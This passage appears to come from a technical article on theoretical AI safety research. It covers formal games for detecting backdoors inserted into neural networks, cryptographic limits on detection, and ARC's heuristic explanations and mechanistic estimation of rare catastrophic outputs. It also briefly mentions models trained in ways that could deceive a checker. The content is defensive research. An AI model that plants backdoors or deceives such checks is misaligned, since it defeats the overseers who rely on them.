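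1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and a clean function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must differ from f on x\*, but may differ on at most a share ε of the inputs from D.
4. With probability 1/2, the defender receives f and a fresh random input. Otherwise it receives f\* and the trigger. It sees the complete description of the function and can draw labelled examples from it, and has to say which case it is in.

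The class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

It matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing the trigger. Suppose the order were reversed and F contained the point functions, each of which outputs 1 on a single input. The attacker could then remove a backdoor instead of inserting one, by letting f be the point function for x\* and f\* the point function for some other random input. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would see a random point function and an unrelated random input, and could only guess.

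If the defender has unlimited computing time, its chance of winning for a given ε depends almost entirely on the VC dimension d of the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender loses with probability proportional to d·ε, up to 1/2, which is no better than guessing. The defender therefore almost always wins if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

To win, the defender uses about 1/(5ε) labelled examples to predict the function's normal answer on the suspicious input, then compares the prediction with the actual answer. Even if the function has a backdoor, the sample usually contains no input on which the function differs from the clean one, so the prediction is probably the clean answer. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. With the constants in the proof, the defender loses with probability at most about 15·d·ε. In the other direction,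 some set of d inputs can be given any combination of labels. If D is uniform on these inputs and ε is at least 1/d, the attacker can change a single label and produce a function as plausible as the original.

The VC dimension of a class of networks is at most the number of bits in their weights. For 10^9 eight-bit weights, the bound guarantees 99 per cent confidence if the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in 12 trillion. A rarer flaw is harder to find with random tests, but it is easier to recognise here because the defender already has the suspicious input and the flaw affects fewer of the examples.

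However, the prediction method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class *efficiently defendable* if, for every δ, the defender can win with probability 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, provided ε is below some inverse polynomial in the same quantities. They prove several results about this:

- If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples, the class is efficiently defendable, by the same voting method.
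- The converse fails, at least when all programs can consult a random function. A class of random functions is impossible to learn efficiently but trivial to defend, because any two of them differ on about half of all inputs and the attacker has no permitted f\*.
- The class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable, under two cryptographic assumptions. One is that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The other is that *indistinguishability obfuscation* exists, an efficient way to rewrite circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits was the original.

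In the result for circuits, the attacker changes the answer on only one of the 2^n inputs, and no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than a coin flip, even when given both the circuit and the trigger. ReLU networks can simulate Boolean circuits with little increase in size, so the same limit applies to networks of polynomial size. The result covers networks that an attacker writes by hand and does not show that ordinary training ever produces such cases.

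Christiano and colleagues state the theorem for defenders without advice. Their proof turns a successful defender into an algorithm that breaks one of the two assumptions. If the defender uses advice, the algorithm uses the same advice. The theorem therefore extends to defenders with advice, provided the assumptions hold against non-uniform attackers.

Some classes have a much simpler defence. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. For trees of polynomial size and uniformly random inputs, the defender can follow the suspicious input to its leaf and flag it if the leaf is unusually deep. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^(−60). A leaf at depth k receives a share 2^(−k) of all inputs, so a random input ends at depth 30 or more with probability less than one in a million. The trigger leads to one leaf in the clean tree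 and one in the backdoored tree, and the two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. Since the trees may disagree on at most a share 2^(−60) of inputs, the two depths must add up to at least 60. The clean leaf is almost certainly shallower than 30, so the backdoored leaf is deeper than 30.

This defence needs no labelled examples and takes no longer than evaluating the tree once, which is faster than any learning algorithm. It works because a tree's structure shows how unusual an input's path is. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth have an efficient defence. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits from examples, so an efficient defence would have to use something other than learning.

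## Explanations supplied with a network

A trained network's weights reveal much less on their own than a decision tree's branches do, but someone who understood the network could describe its structure in a string that a program can use. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, proposes verifiers that read such a string together with the network. ARC calls the string advice, but it depends on the network, so it is a certificate. It may be as long as the network, and it need not make sense to a person.

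### Short proofs and loose bounds

The strictest explanation of why a network works is a proof. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer to find the largest of several numbers, then wrote a series of proofs that gave lower bounds on its accuracy. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes the trade-off between the length of these proofs and the tightness of their bounds. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. The claim that at least 0 per cent of its answers are right needs almost no proof. *Compact proofs* fall between these extremes and use knowledge of how the network computes its answer. Someone who understands the network better can prove the same bound in fewer steps, or a tighter bound in the same number.

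The checker does not have to trust whoever wrote a compact proof. But ARC, which supported the work, doubts that such proofs will ever cover large networks, because a proof must bound every interaction between the network's parts, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Suppose a network gives the right answer by a margin of 5, and 100 minor interactions can each shift the margin by 0.1 in either direction. In the worst case they all shift it the same way, for a total of 10, so a proof that bounds them one by one fails. If their directions are unrelated, the total shift is typically about 1, and the chance that it reaches −5 is about one in 3.5 million. Turning this estimate into a proof would require showing that the directions are unrelated, and mathematicians often cannot prove an absence of structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros.

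ARC therefore proposes *heuristic explanations*, which point out some structure and treat everything else as random. Unlike a proof, such an explanation may have to change when someone finds more structure. Gabriel Wu wrote one for Gross and colleagues' transformer, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven lower bounds did. Unlike those bounds, the estimates could have been too high.

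ARC compares heuristic explanations by counting coincidences in bits. It adds the number of arbitrary choices in an explanation to the improbability of the behaviour given that explanation. ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs that outputs "true" on all 256 combinations. The circuit has two halves that read the same inputs, and a final OR gate joins them.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left unexplained | Total |
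|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true three times in four | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is a proof, because it shows that one half is the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always true. The first two improvements are not proofs, but they still make the behaviour less surprising.

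### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that when an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits. Every gate in such a circuit maps its possible inputs one-to-one onto its possible outputs, so the whole circuit permutes the strings it acts on.

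Let C be a reversible circuit on 3n bits. It has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros leads to an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and a string π, such that:

- For every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C such that V accepts (C, π).
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, there is no π such that V accepts (C, π).

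The property would be an outrageous coincidence in a random permutation. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each leads to an output that ends in n zeros with probability 2^(−n). Treating these events as independent, the probability that none of them happens is about

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 20, this probability is about 10^(−455,000). ARC suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, with each gate acting on three bits. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10^69,700 such circuits. If each behaved like a random permutation, the expected number with the property would be far less than one.

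Yet some circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has it for some reason of this kind, and a short string can point V to that reason.

V may also accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. Only 2^n values of those 2n bits end in n zeros, so on average one of them leads to an output that also ends in n zeros, and the probability that none does is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V has to accept all the circuits of this kind that have the property, and it probably cannot tell them from the 63 per cent that lack it. A random circuit is almost never of this kind, but a dishonest supplier could choose one deliberately, so an accepted string is weaker evidence about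 a circuit from an unknown supplier than about a random one.

### Why 99 per cent

If V had to reject every circuit that lacks P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, because deciding whether a circuit has P is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because a bad input is a short proof that a circuit lacks P. ARC shows that it is coNP-hard by translating satisfiability into a question about reversible circuits.

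Let D be a Boolean circuit with n input bits and one output bit. Let C′ act on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. If D(x) = 1, C′ changes nothing, and if D(x) = 0, it flips every bit of z. Applying C′ twice restores the input, so C′ is reversible. If the input ends in n zeros, the output ends in n zeros when D(x) = 1 and in n ones when D(x) = 0. C′ therefore has property P exactly when D outputs 0 on every x, that is, when D is *unsatisfiable*. ARC's footnote mistakenly has "satisfiable" here. With the correction, the translation shows that deciding P is coNP-hard, as ARC claims.

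Even with the best advice, certificates almost certainly cannot exist for all circuits with P and for no others, because they would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. The same argument limits certificates for safe networks. Requiring V to reject only 99 per cent of random circuits avoids this problem and allows V to accept the random circuits that have P, as it must.

If NP equals coNP, the conjecture is true, since V could then accept exactly the circuits with property P. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that NP differs from coNP, and hence from the class P, which theorists have failed to do for half a century. A proof seems just as remote. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it is unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. The most convincing support would be a particular verifier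 that withstands attempts to find exceptions.

ARC's first version used circuits with one output bit that always output 1. ARC dropped it because V could ignore π and run the circuit on a few pseudorandom inputs. Many natural kinds of random circuit also compute a constant function, so a constant output would not be surprising. The second version used circuits from 2n bits to n bits that never output the all-zeros string. If a circuit with these input and output sizes behaves like a random function, about one input in 2^n gives all zeros, so a few tests will not find one. But random circuits of this kind still did not behave like random functions, and ARC moved to reversible circuits because they do.

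A follow-up argument raises the 99 per cent but needs an extra assumption. V wrongly accepts a circuit C if C lacks P but V accepts some string for it. A bad input and an accepted string together prove this, so the question of whether V wrongly accepts C is in NP, and one can translate it into a new reversible circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when V wrongly accepts C. A stricter verifier also requires an accepted string for f(C). If C has P, so does f(C), and both strings exist. If V wrongly accepts C, then f(C) lacks P and may have no accepted string. The extra assumption is that f(C) has none for at least some fixed share of the wrongly accepted circuits. If the share is one half, 14 rounds reduce the error from 1 per cent to less than one in a million. But if each translation squares the circuit's size S, the last circuit has size S^16,384. The argument's author nevertheless thinks the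 conjecture is false.

### Random networks in place of random circuits

Readers of ARC's post wanted a closer connection to trained networks, and one proposed replacing P with the property that a transformer predicts a certain kind of text well on average. This is closer to ARC's goal but has the same weakness as ARC's first version. As with a public test list, a large enough set of random texts gives an accurate estimate of average error for every transformer of a given size at once, provided the error on a single text has a fixed upper limit. Under standard assumptions about pseudorandom generators, V can replace the random texts with texts it computes itself. V can then reject nearly all random transformers and accept all the good ones without using an explanation, so a useful conjecture needs a property that sampling cannot settle.

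In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) ask which random networks behave like random functions. They draw the weights from a normal distribution and scale them so that typical values stay the same size from layer to layer. They follow the correlation k between a unit's values on two different inputs. In a very wide network, each layer changes k in a way that depends only on the *activation function*, the function that every unit applies to its weighted sum.

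If two inputs have correlation k = 0, their correlation after one layer is the square of the activation function's average divided by the average of its square, with both averages taken over a standard normal input. For ReLU this is 1/π, or about 0.32. The correlation rises to about 0.49 after the second layer and 0.60 after the third, and it keeps rising towards 1. Deep random ReLU networks therefore treat all inputs nearly alike. Subtracting ReLU's average, 1/√(2π), from its output makes the correlation fall towards zero instead. For example, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43 and then 0.36 in the next two layers. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation between two inputs that are not multiples of each other decays to zero exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, also meets this condition.

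The approximation applies to wide networks, and its error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the width. The outputs of random reversible circuits are exponentially close to independent, so a network might need exponential width to match them.

Dunbar and Aaronson then state a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. The supposedly rare property is that none of the 2^n inputs made of 1s and −1s produces an output with only negative numbers, but this property is not rare enough. The final weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so each input produces an all-negative output with probability exactly 2^(−n), and the expected number of such inputs is one. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37 per cent of networks have no such input. V would have to accept all of these networks and also reject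 99 per cent of random networks, which is impossible. Restricting the property to the first n/2 outputs would repair the statement, because the expected number of inputs that make all of those outputs negative would be 2^(n/2). Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

### The matching sampling principle

In more recent work, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) seeks an estimate instead of a verdict. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. Developers could then train the model to make catastrophes less likely, but they would have to estimate probabilities far too small to measure with random tests.

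Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three events occur together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the events are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^(−18), and finding one by random sampling takes about 10^18 runs. Somebody who knows this structure can instead estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them, which ARC says takes about three million runs. But a million runs per event would often miss the event altogether, and estimating each probability with a typical error of 10 per cent takes about 100 million. The total of 300 million is still less than a billionth of 10^18. This method depends entirely on the events being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability of a catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

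The *matching sampling principle* claims that such explanations always exist. Let M_θ be a network with weights θ that outputs a number for each input x. An estimator G receives θ, an explanation π and a tolerance ε. In ARC's first version, for every choice of weights there is a π, no longer than a constant times the length of θ, for which G meets three conditions:

1. Its running time is at most a constant times that of 1/ε² runs of the network.
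2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of M_θ(x), which is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs.
3. It is *mechanistic*, meaning that it derives its estimate from the network's structure.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of the third condition. Its working rule, given in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), is that an estimator may never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, suppose π suggests an average output of 0, and G runs the network on 100 of the 2^n inputs and gets 1 each time. G's estimate should then be 100/2^n, whereas sampling would give 1. If the network does output 1 on every input, the explanation must be in π.

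ARC does not expect π to explain everything. In another of its examples, a circuit has 100 input bits but uses only the first ten, and by chance it outputs 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. Here π contains the fact that only ten bits matter, and G runs the circuit on all 1,024 combinations to find the exact average. Distinguishing 49 from 50 per cent by random sampling takes about 10,000 samples. If G has time for only 512 runs, it assigns each remaining combination a 50 per cent chance of outputting 1 and does only slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle is limited to matching sampling.

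The first version has a loophole, since π could contain the average and G could copy it. ARC therefore gives the network a second input c, the *context*. For example, c might be a user's question, while x stands for the random choices in the model's reply. G must estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c. Its squared error only has to match that of sampling on average over c, because a particular context could encode an arbitrary program that π has no information about. Since π must be fixed before c is drawn and is too short to list the answers for all contexts, it has to contain something that helps with most of them.

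The error bound is easy to meet for very rare events. The forum post *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that a guess of zero is already very accurate in absolute terms. If an event has probability p, the guess has a squared error of p², and the bound allows about ε²p, so zero passes whenever p is below about ε². With the computing time of a million runs, an estimator could answer "zero" for every catastrophe rarer than one in a million and still match sampling. For ARC's purpose, the estimator has to do much better than the principle requires. ARC hopes that a method good enough to match sampling on all networks will far outperform sampling on trained ones, which have more structure to exploit.

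### Explaining a network while training it

A developer needs a way to find an explanation, and ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle adds one. A training program T turns a string s of random bits into weights, where s includes the starting weights and the random choices of training data. For every such T, there should be an explaining program E that receives the same s and produces π. E may take at most a constant times as long as T, and G's squared error, averaged over both c and s, must match that of sampling. If E takes as long as T, training with an explanation takes twice as long as training alone.

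E is meant to track the training and record each piece of structure as it forms. ARC gives a cryptographic reason for this. If indistinguishability obfuscation exists, an explainer given only the finished weights cannot succeed in the worst case, but one that had access to the network before it was obfuscated might.

In this version, G does not test whether π is true. Suppose T tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high. E can detect this and record that the network is an outlier, but it cannot give a short proof, so G has to accept the record. ARC considers a version in which G can verify the explanation, but this would multiply G's running time by the length of θ, which would be prohibitive for large networks.

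| String | What the checker gets | Trust needed in the string | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proof | A lower bound on accuracy | None | Every network |
| Explanation of a rare property | Evidence that a circuit has the property | None, but some circuits without it pass | Random circuits |
| Explanation for the sampling principle | An estimate of an average | Complete | The average over contexts and training runs |

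### Random networks and small trained ones

The strongest results so far are for untrained networks, for which the explanation is empty. The simplest case shows how to estimate an average output without sampling. Suppose a ReLU unit receives two independent standard normal inputs with weights 3 and 4. Their weighted sum is normal with standard deviation 5, so the unit's average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Sampling would take about 21,000 runs to estimate this average with a typical error of 1 per cent.

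Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer exactly normal. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), feedforward networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Their algorithm works layer by layer to the output, using the *cumulants* of one layer's values, up to some order K, to approximate those of the next. The first cumulants are averages, the second are variances and covariances, and higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. For a network of width n and fixed depth, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K.

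Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to only n/ε², on average over random weights. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions and a squared error of at most about 1/n², so the advantage appears only at high accuracy.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports experiments on ReLU networks up to 256 units wide. At that width, the best versions of the method needed about 1,000 times less arithmetic than sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These figures count arithmetic operations. According to the paper, the current programs often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised them for the hardware.

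The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a random network's final units exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For probabilities near one in 570,000, where that many samples would almost certainly contain no example, the estimates had a relative error below 30 per cent. They remained better than all the alternatives tested until the probabilities were almost 100 times lower.

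Earlier experiments were less favourable to mechanistic methods. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, reports that methods that use a network's internals beat naive sampling. But the best earlier estimators relied on importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to trigger the event and corrects for this afterwards. They still used samples, so they were not mechanistic in ARC's sense.

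Training breaks the assumptions behind the new algorithm. The algorithm keeps the lowest-order departures from a normal distribution, but in a trained network some particular high-order departures may matter most. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update an explanation after each step of training, so that it always specifies the departures G has to track. Wu and colleagues trained a network eight units wide to imitate a random network 16 units wide, using their estimates in place of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

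ARC has also studied networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights. The explanation for such a network lists coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, and E can probably learn them alongside the weights. When ARC described this work in 2025, it had not found an efficient way to compute the average output from those coefficients.

Even tiny networks have proved difficult to understand once fully trained. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks trained on simple tasks. According to 4o4 AI's summary of the release, also titled *AlgZoo*, the networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and the largest that ARC more or less fully understands has 32. *AlgZoo* describes one that ARC has failed to understand, a recurrent network with 432 parameters and 16 hidden units that reads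 ten numbers and reports the position of the second largest. Running this network on ten thousand random sequences would take almost no time and give its accuracy to within about a percentage point. Yet ARC says in *AlgZoo* that a mechanistic estimate that merely matched sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

### Whether such strings exist, and who could find them

Obfuscation shows that a short explanation can exist even if nobody can find it by reading the finished network. Suppose somebody obfuscates a circuit that has a short explanation. An explanation of the obfuscated circuit can contain the original circuit, its explanation and the random bits used in the obfuscation. A verifier repeats the obfuscation, confirms that the result is the circuit it received, and relies on the original explanation. The strings that ARC needs could therefore exist even for networks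 that no efficient inspector can explain. This is an argument against one kind of counterexample, but it does not help with a network whose behaviour has no simple origin.

Results on random networks support the broader claim only indirectly. They confirm that treating unexplained parts as random can beat sampling when those parts really are random, but they don't show whether training adds only structure that a string of moderate length can describe. ARC argues that a network with much more structure than its weights can hold would be an outrageous coincidence, but this argument assumes the principle it is supposed to support.

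It is also unclear what the strings should contain. ARC's best guess is that they should contain a compressed description of how the weights arose. For instance, a short program and a random seed determine everything about AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. But the shortest description may take as long to unpack as the original training took, so ARC imagines a series of longer descriptions that take less time to unpack. Its May 2026 post adds that if a network begins by computing a one-way function of its own weights, compressing the weights may miss the structure that matters, because that structure is in the function's output.

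By June 2026 ARC had no non-trivial example of a structured network that it fully understood in this way. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that continued failure on such examples "will be a huge red flag". It adds that nobody has yet formulated a precise conjecture for a related hope, that of recognising when a model does well for the wrong reasons. ARC has nonetheless increased its commitment to the search for mechanistic explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, its returning executive director calls the search an ambitious bet and makes it the main focus of the next six months.

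Real inputs add another difficulty, because the principle assumes a distribution that someone can write down. No analysis of a model's weights can show how often its users ask for homework help. ARC would estimate such facts from samples, on the grounds that nobody has optimised users' questions to deceive the checker, whereas training may have optimised the model to do so. An attacker who chooses the questions would undermine this reasoning.

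Even if E works, it is more useful to a developer than to a customer. A developer who runs T and E on its own computers knows that the explanation describes the actual training. A customer who receives only θ and π cannot tell whether the seller ran E honestly, left out a step, or replaced the weights afterwards. With the code, the data and the random bits, the customer could rerun both programs and compare the results, but that would take as much computation as training the network again.
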